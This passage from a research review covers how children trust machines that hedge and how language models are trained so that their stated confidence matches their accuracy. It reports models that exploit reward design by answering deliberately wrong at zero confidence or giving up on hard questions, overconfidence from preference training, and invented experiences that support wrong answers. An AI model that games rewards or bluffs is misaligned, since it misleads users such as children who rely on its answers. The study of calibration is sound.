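It's less clear that these failures upset children. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite Yarosh and colleagues and Oranç and Ruggeri when they write that young children can become frustrated with smart speakers that don't answer. But Oranç and Ruggeri analysed what children asked next, not how they felt, and the summary by Yarosh and colleagues describes children getting stuck but doesn't mention frustration. Lovato and colleagues describe another study, in which a bug stopped a tablet game from picking up preschoolers' speech. Most of the children kept repeating themselves, or varied their tone and pronunciation, until an adult encouraged them to stop. There is better evidence that young children persist, often with methods that don't work.

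All of these devices were older than today's chatbots, which can usually make sense of a clumsy question. Rewording a question helps when a machine has misunderstood it, but a chatbot may have a good reason for declining to answer. A child who assumes it has misunderstood her may keep rewording the question until she gets an answer that could be only a guess. According to Yarosh's summary, voice assistants gave few clues about why they were having trouble. If a chatbot says only "I don't know", a child likewise can't tell whether to reword her question, ask somebody else or accept that nobody knows.

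## How children's judgements change when the speaker is a machine

Children judge machines by their track record, much as they judge people. By about age five, many will believe a robot that has been right rather than an adult who has been wrong. It is much less clear whether the findings on confident and hesitant speakers also apply to machines. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hedging affects children's belief in an AI's factual answer.

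Many children also think a smart speaker or search engine can answer almost any factual question, which they wouldn't expect of a stranger in a video. So "I'm not sure" may mean something different to them when it comes from a machine.

### Robots and computers with a track record

Danovitch and Alzahabi (2013) ran a selective trust experiment with computers in place of people. According to *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), young children relied on the computer that had been accurate earlier, both for the names of unfamiliar objects and for facts they didn't know.

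Making the machine compete with a person is a harder test. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, a study from Concordia University in Montreal, three- and five-year-olds chose between a competent robot and an incompetent human. The robot, Nao, is 58 cm tall and has a head, arms and legs. Five-year-olds accepted Nao's names for new objects, even though they knew it had mechanical insides. Three-year-olds trusted the robot and the human equally. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Cozmo, a robot that doesn't look human, and again only the five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot.

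Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, also removed speech, using robots that gave information only by gesturing. Five-year-olds still preferred an accurate robot to an incompetent human. Children this age can therefore learn from a machine that doesn't look or talk like a person, which makes it more likely that these findings also apply to a chatbot with no face or voice.

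Three-year-olds in the gesture study noticed which speaker was accurate but hesitated to choose the robot. One reason may be that very young children are more forgiving of people than of robots. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, showed each of 120 Singaporean children aged three to five either a robot or an adult naming familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly. Among children who had seen the speaker get the names wrong, the younger ones trusted the human more than the robot, but the older ones did not.

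Geng, Zeng and Huang found in *Living in a digital ecology* (2025) that three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots according to how accurate the machines had been, but trusted humans in general, even those who had been wrong.

Older children sometimes make this allowance for people too. *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty* (Plate, Shutts and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which children aged four to nine looked for coins under eight rocks on a screen. Before each choice, a pointing hand showed where another player supposedly thought the coin was. When this advice was right only half the time, or only one time in ten, children still followed it more often than its accuracy justified. This effect didn't appear in a second experiment, where children thought a computer glitch had produced the pointing hand. But a chatbot's answer resembles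 a person's advice much more than a glitch does, so this result may have little relevance to chatbots.

Other studies found no such advantage for people, or found the reverse. In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), preschool and school-age children played with either a human or a robot that gained, lost and then regained their trust. Which one they played with generally made no substantial difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that both children and adults in China trusted voice assistants more than people.

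These results may conflict less than they seem. The Singaporean children favoured people only after the speaker had made mistakes, whereas the Chinese experiment comparing assistants with people varied the subject of the question, not the speaker's accuracy. Young children could trust a machine more than a person at first and also lose that trust sooner when it makes mistakes. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different devices in different countries.

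### Mistakes, apologies and "I think"

A chatbot is usually right but sometimes wrong, so a child's reaction to a first mistake matters more in practice than her reaction to a robot that is always wrong. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tested reactions to a first mistake with 168 children aged four to seven.

The children played an online guessing game with a partner, either a Nao robot or a young woman, who appeared in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds, the child saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names for it. The partner suggested a name, the child chose one, and the game showed which was correct. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

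After each mistake, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", and others added "I am so sorry". A third group pointed a finger and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

Children trusted the robot and the woman at similar rates overall. In the first round, when they knew nothing about their partner, 62% followed the robot's suggestion and 61% followed the woman's, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Trust rose after the partner had been right twice. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of children, depending on the version of the game, still followed the partner in the next round. After a second mistake, the rate fell to between 25% and 43% in most versions, which is no better than guessing.

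When a robot merely admitted its mistake, older children trusted it less than younger children did. Older children were more forgiving when the robot apologised, and their odds of following it were about 3.3 times their odds of following a woman who gave the same apology. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children expect people to apologise out of politeness, so an apology from a robot may seem more sincere.

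This last result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had planned a different main analysis, and splitting the 28 children in each version of the game by age leaves only about 14 per group. Plausible values for the 3.3 figure range from 1.1 to 10.2. Even if the effect is real, it might not be a good thing, because an apology that keeps a child trusting a machine after repeated mistakes adds to overtrust.

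The partner also hedged in every round. The robot or the woman said something like "I think it is a lorp", and the experimenter then repeated that the partner "thinks" so. Most children followed this suggestion from a robot they had never seen before, so "I think" clearly didn't stop them. We can't tell whether it made them more cautious, because no partner ever said "It is a lorp" without hedging.

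The game probably made the hedge easy to ignore, because the children didn't know what the object was called and everyone was supposed to be guessing. A child who asks a chatbot about Saturn isn't playing a guessing game and may expect the chatbot to know the answer.

### What children expect a machine to know

Flanagan and colleagues found that children who thought a robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more overall. Believing that it could think, or tell good from bad, made no such difference. How adults describe a machine can change children's beliefs about it. In *The Minds That Matter*, children rated a robot described as having a "mind" as intelligent and wanted to learn from it, while they saw a robot described as having a "heart" as kind.

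Many children think highly of the machines they already use. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) reports a survey of 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools. Almost all had a smart speaker at home, and 79% agreed that Alexa was smart. When asked whether it always gave correct information, 35% said yes, 44% said maybe and 21% said no.

About two-thirds of the children accepted that Alexa could be wrong, even though most of them called it smart. The 11-year-olds were especially likely to hold both views. In interviews, children often said Alexa was smart because it could access many facts quickly, and they generally ranked it above children but below scientists. A child who thinks this way can accept that an assistant knows a great deal even when it says "I'm not sure" about one answer.

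Children's expectations of a machine also depend on the subject. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) studied when children trust voice assistants and summarised the results in *Can we Google That?* (2024). Children under six were more likely to say they could learn about a person from an unfamiliar smart speaker than from that person's friend. By seven, children recognised that personal information is easier to get from another person.

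*Can we Google That?* also reports a newer experiment with 205 children aged 4 to 12. The children heard how somebody had used Google, Alexa or the internet to answer a question, and then said whether the source could answer questions like that in real life. In one example, Alexa gave the date of a friend's birthday, and in another, a web page named the film that would win a big award in ten years.

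Older children were more likely than younger ones to say that these sources could answer questions about celebrities and the near future, and less likely to say so about ordinary people and the distant future. Children under six disagreed about what the sources could do, but were usually sure of their own opinion. A preschooler may therefore not find it odd when a machine claims to know her friend's birthday, and may not expect it to hedge.

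One of the near-future answers contained a hedge, since the search results gave "a good chance" of rain on Sunday. Children were also least certain of their own judgements about near-future questions. The hedge may not explain this, because the weather is uncertain however a search engine words the forecast, and the experiment didn't vary the wording separately from the subject.

Trust in technology seems to peak in the primary school years. The podcast Parenting Understood (2025) describes research by Girouard-Hallam in which young children were sceptical, trust was highest at about seven to ten, and it then declined as children became more discerning. This fits work by Wang and colleagues (2019), cited by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, in which by age seven children preferred the internet to sources such as peers or teachers.

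This finding seems to conflict with the guessing game, where trust fell between the ages of four and seven. But the older children in that game trusted both the woman and the robot less, so they may have been more careful about believing what anyone told them. Asking children which source knows more is also different from asking whether they will accept a particular answer.

### Whom children would rather ask

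Children don't prefer machines for everything. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard at the University of Michigan asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health, giving them two options at a time from a doctor, a grown-up and an AI chatbot.

| Choice | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Doctor or chatbot | 98% |
| Doctor or grown-up | 96% |
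| Grown-up or chatbot | 60% |

Children clearly recognised the doctor's expertise. The choice between a grown-up and a chatbot was much closer, with 60% preferring to ask the grown-up and 40% the chatbot. Their reasons included how credible each source was (38%), beliefs about technology (29%), what people can and can't do (19%), and how comfortable they'd feel with a person (19%). Some who chose the grown-up may have wanted sympathy more than accuracy, so the 60% doesn't measure how many children doubt what chatbots say about health.

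The study also asked children to choose a source before hearing any answer. Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) planned a more direct experiment, in which 216 children of the same ages would judge the reliability of answers to health-related science questions from a human or a chatbot.

Children who have used a chatbot tend to trust it. Vahedian Movahed and Martin built one that answered questions only about astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs, and watched 63 American pupils in first grade and sixth to eighth grade use it for three to ten minutes each. Pupils called it "smart" and "knowledgeable" and said they could trust it.

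Some children tested the chatbot before trusting it. A seventh-grader whom the researchers call Shandra asked it how big a T. rex was, which dinosaur could fly and how big a pterodactyl was, all of which she already knew. It answered correctly, and she concluded that it was a credible source. But her questions were easy, so the correct answers were weak evidence that it could handle harder ones. Her chatbot ran on a model that was already old in 2025, and a current one would pass this sort of test even more easily.

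*Hey Curio, Can You Tell Me More?* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of children's questions and trust. Ozturk and colleagues cite it, among other studies, as evidence that children often judge conversational agents to be more knowledgeable and reliable than they are, especially when the agents reveal little about their limits. Curio is a children's question-answering app with a cat character. In Harvard LearnLab's *Science and Curiosity with AI*, children use it at home several times a week for two weeks and talk about AI before and afterwards. Unlike a ten-minute session, studies like this could show whether trust changes once the novelty wears off.

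### Chatbots that children designed

In most of this research, children judge machines that other people built. In Ozturk and colleagues' study, the 115 learners built 119 chatbots of their own, some for schoolwork and some for hobbies such as games, and used a confidence slider to set how sure each one should sound.

The slider had three positions. At 1, the chatbot hedged. At 2, the starting position, it suggested an answer and told the user to check it. At 3, it asserted the answer. A separate transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its limits, sources and any uncertainty.

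| Group | Learners | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school, second and third grade | 76 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school, ages 10 to 13 | 24 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school, ages 14 to 18 | 15 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups set their chatbots' confidence significantly higher than the high schoolers did, and transparency significantly lower. No elementary pupil chose the lowest confidence level, and no high schooler chose the lowest transparency level. The high schoolers' chatbots were therefore more likely to sound less sure and to explain what they might not know.

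The middle and high schoolers had lessons on how chatbots make things up, and both groups became more aware of this during the workshops. The software also rewrote some answers to make them false, without telling the learners, whenever it rated their instructions to the chatbot as poor. Even so, many middle schoolers turned confidence up, so knowing that AI makes mistakes evidently didn't convince them that it should sound less certain.

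Some of the middle schoolers' 34 hobby chatbots were jokes. Five gave wrong answers on purpose, and another five gave nonsense or went off topic. One student instructed a chatbot never to admit that it was wrong. Another student made one chatbot to mislead people and one to answer science questions, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were supposed to do.

That student used "trustworthy" to mean something like "works as intended", as one might trust a trick coin to land on heads. This is a problem for surveys, because a child who says she trusts a chatbot may not mean that she believes its answers. Some children used the word in another way. An elementary teacher described a pupil who couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten everyone's picnic.

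Middle schoolers set confidence high even on chatbots for schoolwork, so their joke chatbots don't explain the high settings. Their schoolwork chatbots averaged 2.69, slightly above their overall average, compared with 2.13 for the high schoolers' schoolwork chatbots. At least one middle schooler matched confidence to the task, though. The student who had turned confidence "way up" on a deliberately wrong chatbot set a schoolwork chatbot to medium so that users could correct it.

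The chatbots also did not always do what their designers intended. Ozturk and colleagues had an AI model score 61 of them from 1 to 4 on how well their responses matched the learner's design. The average was 2.84, and only 45% of responses adequately matched the chatbot's stated purpose. The middle schoolers' hobby chatbots scored lowest. So even a child who judges a chatbot only by whether it does its job could be trusting it too much.

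#### What teenagers said about confident chatbots

High schoolers were more likely to say that trust depends on a chatbot admitting its limits. One student thought that turning confidence down and transparency up made a chatbot more trustworthy. Another set both confidence and assertiveness to high and found that the chatbot was "kind of stubborn" when it was wrong and wouldn't accept a correction. With both set to medium, it changed its answer.

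The second student's complaint was partly about assertiveness rather than hedging. Assertiveness controlled whether the chatbot held its position when a user disagreed, and a chatbot could sound sure at first and still change its answer after a good objection. It could also change its answer after a bad one, which would not help a teenager who was mistaken. But the student had noticed that a confident manner has an important drawback, because it can make a mistake harder to correct.

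These comments come from only 11 high schoolers, whom Ozturk and colleagues interviewed just after they had spent weeks learning about chatbot errors and trustworthy design. The course may have strongly influenced their views, and teenagers without such lessons might be happy with a chatbot that always sounds sure.

#### How much the age difference means

The age groups attended different programmes. The elementary pupils, from rural schools, took part for an hour a day over 13 days of a summer programme. They used a version of the software in which they turned a toy into a talking character. The middle schoolers attended a two-day camp at a university, and the high schoolers met online once a week for six weeks. Ozturk and colleagues say that they can't attribute the differences between the groups to age alone, and that other researchers should treat them as ideas to test.

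The comparison also treated each of the 58 middle-school chatbots as a separate observation, although they came from only 24 students. If a few students liked confident chatbots and built several, the difference would look more certain than it is.

The slider results are better evidence of how children want a chatbot to sound than of which answers they accept. Setting confidence high doesn't show that a child would believe a confident chatbot. The researchers think that younger learners may have seen sounding certain as a mark of trustworthiness. But a seven-year-old might turn confidence up because a chatbot that sounds bold is more fun, and nobody interviewed the elementary pupils to find out.

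### Hedged answers from a machine

Several studies come close to testing how children react when a machine hedges. In the smart-speaker experiment on unknowable questions, one device said it didn't know and gave no answer for the child to believe or doubt. Flanagan and colleagues' robot always said "I think", so there were no unhedged answers from it to compare. Ozturk and colleagues let learners move the slider, which in effect varied confidence, but they didn't measure whether anyone believed the answers more at one setting than another.

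The four- and five-year-olds tested by Brosseau-Liard and colleagues favoured the confident speaker when they didn't know how accurate the speakers had been before. Five-year-olds also treat accurate robots as good sources, so they would probably prefer a confident robot to one that shrugged and said "I guess". A typed "I think" might influence them much less.

It is harder to predict how children of about seven to ten will interpret a chatbot's hedging. If they expect the chatbot to know nearly everything, a hedge could stand out and make them check the answer. They could equally decide that a machine that knows so much must be right and that "I think" is just how it talks. The Scottish survey suggests that both kinds of child exist, since some thought Alexa was always correct and others didn't.

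In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that adults agreed less often with an AI system that hedged in the first person, and answered more accurately themselves. It is unknown whether teenagers would respond the same way.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment in education, which tested chatbots that helped people learn science and technical subjects. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. In a separate comparison, shorter answers helped learners spot faulty logic. The researchers describe the participants as learners, not children, so the results can't show how younger users would respond.

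Constant hedging doesn't show which answers to doubt. Some learners stopped relying on the chatbot, and the researchers concluded that it needed to express uncertainty more credibly. A child who sees "I'm not sure" above every answer, including the ones she knows are right, would have good reason to ignore the warning.

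## Training a model so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy

Researchers can now train a model to state a confidence level, such as 70%, that roughly matches how often it is right on the kinds of question it was trained on. These numbers are less reliable on other subjects. Someone must then choose the word a child sees in place of 70%, and the rating studies used to make that choice were done with adults.

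The training experiments didn't involve children either. They used trivia, science and maths questions, and the listeners were adults or other models.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. The easiest way to estimate its confidence is to use the probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer. But that probability reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even if the claim is hardly in doubt.

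Token probabilities can also be far too high. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and once that reasoning includes "so it must be Saturn", the word "Saturn" is nearly certain to follow as the answer, however bad the reasoning was. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that this inflated their models' answer probabilities.

In another method, P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Companies usually hide token probabilities in their commercial models, so outside researchers often sample many answers to each question and measure how far they agree, as Liu and Cohan did. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 takes much less computation, as does reading the hedges in its ordinary answers, which are normally all that a child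 sees.

### Measuring the match

Researchers mostly use three measures. The first, **expected calibration error** (ECE), sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the groups. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

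The **Brier score** is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence in an answer and a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or **AUROC**, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

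Ada and Ben, who each got eight out of ten answers right, show how these measures differ. Suppose Ada now says "100%" for five answers, all of them right, and "60%" for the other five, three of which are right. Ben says "80%" every time. A third speaker, Cleo, gives the same answers as Ada but says "80%" where Ada says "60%".

| Speaker | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
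| Ben | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Ben's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, a perfect score, even though his confidence numbers don't show which answers to check. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) warn about this problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*.

Cleo is overconfident, but she is a better guide than Ben because her lower number marks the answers that might be wrong. A developer could correct her overconfidence by relabelling her "80%" as "60%", but no relabelling could fix Ben's problem. AUROC therefore matters more than ECE for a child who only has to decide which answers to look up, and reporting a low calibration error isn't enough on its own.

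Different ways of extracting confidence can give very different results for the same model. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared them on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.66 | 0.47 |
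| Hedges after an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Stated number | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.34 | 0.78 |

A reader who used this model's ordinary hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones would have done no better than by tossing a coin, even though repeated sampling shows that the answers contained quite good information about which ones were wrong.

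Another 2025 model, gpt-5-mini, hedged more usefully on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.76. On NQ-Open, an easier set, the AUROC for its hedges fell to 0.54, while the AUROC for its stated numbers was 0.74. Part of the difference may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence when they calculated AUROC. A model that often declines the hardest questions will look good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even if the hedges on its remaining answers have little to do with whether those answers are correct.

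### Why ordinary training favours confident guesses

Models first learn by predicting text, and some of their mistakes begin at this stage. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model will make up at least 20% of birthdays after this stage.

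Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual tests reward guessing. Like many school exams, they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes says "I don't know", and developers use such scores to choose between versions.

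Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks in a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

Researchers also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if the two answers differed. On SimpleQA, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, the usual measure, from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was subtracted for each wrong answer.

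Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so with a three-point penalty a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had left every question blank, even though the prompt explained the scoring.

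The exam argument explains why models seldom say "I don't know", but it explains less about hedges. A grader that looks only at the answer gives "I think it's Saturn" and "It's Saturn" the same mark, so the reward gives the model no incentive to hedge well or badly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states that nothing in the training objective "pushes a confident error down".

Preference training discourages hedging more directly. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated than the models they started from, and blamed preference data that penalise hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also names preference training as a cause of overconfidence, because it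 rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

Preference training doesn't seem to ruin a model's calibration completely. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the confidence levels that preference-trained models stated were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

### Training on stated probabilities

Lin and colleagues believed theirs was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They worked with GPT-3, which was bad at arithmetic in ways that varied a lot with the type of problem, and trained it in four steps:

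1. They divided addition and subtraction problems into many types, for instance by the number of digits.
2. GPT-3 answered 100 problems of each type.
3. They worked out the share it got right for each type and attached that share to every answer of the type. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, each of those answers carried the label "30%".
4. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, each made up of a question, GPT-3's answer and the label.

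The confidence labels were crude. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low one because GPT-3 failed most multiplications of two-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether the model would still match its stated confidence to its accuracy on problems unlike those in training.

It did so only in part. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a rule that gave every answer the same probability. On multiplication and division, the two had nearly equal Brier scores (0.155 for the model and 0.153 for the constant rule), but on a measure similar to ECE the rule's average error was much lower, at 8.5 percentage points against the model's 19. The rule did well there because these problems were about as hard for GPT-3 as the ones in training. Ben's strategy can therefore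 beat training for calibration when the questions stay about equally hard.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The difficulty is designing a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating its confidence.

The Brier score has the right property. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The average penalty is then:

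p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. The rule is therefore a **proper scoring rule**, which means that the honest number gets the best expected score.

The penalty needs to be based on the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, because using the distance itself would teach the model to exaggerate. If an answer had a 60% chance of being right, a model that said "60%" would then receive an average penalty of 0.48, while one that said "100%" would receive only 0.40.

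Used alone, though, the Brier score rewards a trick. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and says "0%" is perfectly calibrated and pays no penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier penalty from an ordinary reward of one point for a right answer, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward then depends on the outcome and the stated confidence as follows:

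| Outcome | Says 100% | Says 50% | Says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets an average reward of 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for stating 100%. A deliberately wrong answer gets at most zero. Because the reward for stating confidence accurately is p², the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

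In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on the Brier score alone. This reward gives a wrong answer the best possible score if the model states zero confidence in it. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero, and by the end of training with rewards of this kind, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

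Even when the reward includes a point for a right answer, the Brier penalty must not be weighted too heavily. If it counts double, the average reward for an honest answer is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then gains by giving up on questions it finds hard. On one set of reading questions, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy under this reward fell from 21% to 10% on the hard ones and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. On a set of maths problems, accuracy collapsed completely. An assistant trained this way could be very well calibrated and still be no help with difficult homework.

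#### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The main training set was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. "New subjects" in the table is an average over six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science.

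| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| New subjects, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| New subjects, correctness reward only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| New subjects, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model like Ben could match the large fall in calibration error, from 0.37 to 0.03. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence, though it is a moderate score. On HotpotQA, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. Ordinary training gave a Brier score of 0.37. Most of the improvement over that came from eliminating general overconfidence, and a smaller part came from telling good answers from bad ones.

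The results on new subjects are more relevant to an assistant for children, because children ask about all kinds of subjects. On new subjects, the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. Damani and colleagues also say that their model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers.

Telling a model to think about its uncertainty works much less well than this training. When the researchers told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

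#### Results from 2026

Several groups have since tried to improve on RLCR. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) has the strongest direct comparison. Its method, C3RL, beat RLCR on both accuracy and calibration when tested on new kinds of question. In the same experiments, a small Llama model trained with RLCR was less accurate than one trained the ordinary way, apparently because it learned to give more wrong answers with low confidence. In theory RLCR never rewards this, but the proof applies to the best possible model, which real training may not produce.

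Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence scores that the model produces, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first uses supervised training to get the model to use the whole range of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence on new questions without needing the right answers. That would suit a children's assistant, since nobody checks whether most of its answers are right.

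Developers can also choose whether a model leans toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues built a family of rewards that discourage deliberate mistakes, ranging from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. Models trained with them mostly erred in the expected direction, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence. On one set of maths problems, however, the most cautious reward cut accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%.

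### Training for a listener

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number, but chatbot users usually see sentences. Two earlier methods train a model to write those sentences by checking what a reader would conclude from them.

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions from it. By this definition, calibration depends on the reader, so the same paragraph could be well calibrated for a doctor and badly calibrated for a nine-year-old.

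The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first stage, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one summary whose confidence reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs answered a music question with the same band, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

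In the second stage, a simulated reader read the model's paragraph and assigned a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. This is another proper scoring rule, so the model did best when its wording led the reader to probabilities that matched how likely each answer was to be right. Both human and simulated readers formed better-calibrated beliefs from this model's text than from that of a version trained only to be factual, and the model was at least as accurate.

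The model's prose would be hard for a child to read. In a sample biography of a Formula One designer, almost every sentence contains a phrase such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" or "I am uncertain whether". The human readers were told to ignore anything they already knew, which makes the test better controlled but less like ordinary reading.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a simpler listener, who either accepts an answer or rejects it. Their speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model then judged how believable each answer sounded. Because it kept drawing on its own knowledge, the researchers blanked out the answer itself and left only the surrounding wording. They ranked the four possible results as follows:

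- **Best:** the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
- **Worse:** the listener rejects a right answer.
- **Worst:** the listener accepts a wrong answer.

The speaker model was then trained on pairs of its own answers to prefer the one with the better result. When people judged answers to 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The trained model hedged or answered "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong.

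The trained model had also learned to sound more authoritative and add more detail when it was right. Children may respond to that too, since they infer how much a speaker knows from how much information the speaker gives. But detail can also mislead, because the untrained models often supported wrong answers with invented experiences, such as a memory of watching a film in the cinema. A child may find such a story more persuasive than an adult would.

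### From 70% to "probably"

Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 publications on stated confidence since 2022 and found that most used only numbers. To judge or produce a hedge in words, a developer has to match phrases to probabilities. Some researchers choose the values themselves, while others take them from surveys that go back as far as 1967. To score hedged biographies, Band and colleagues gave a language model a short list of phrases with probabilities from a 1990 study of human readers and had it estimate the probabilities for other phrases.

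Lin and colleagues divided the confidence scale into five equal parts and gave each a label such as "low" or "medium". GPT-3 did slightly better with meaningless names than with these words. Associations it had learned for the words in earlier training may have interfered.

Tao and colleagues collected the most detailed ratings of how confident AI-written sentences sound. They had four AI models write sentences at five levels of confidence, then sampled 10,000 of the sentences. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each one from 0 to 100. Every survey included five sentences that experts had already rated, and the researchers rejected the whole survey if the worker's ratings of those sentences differed too much from the experts'.

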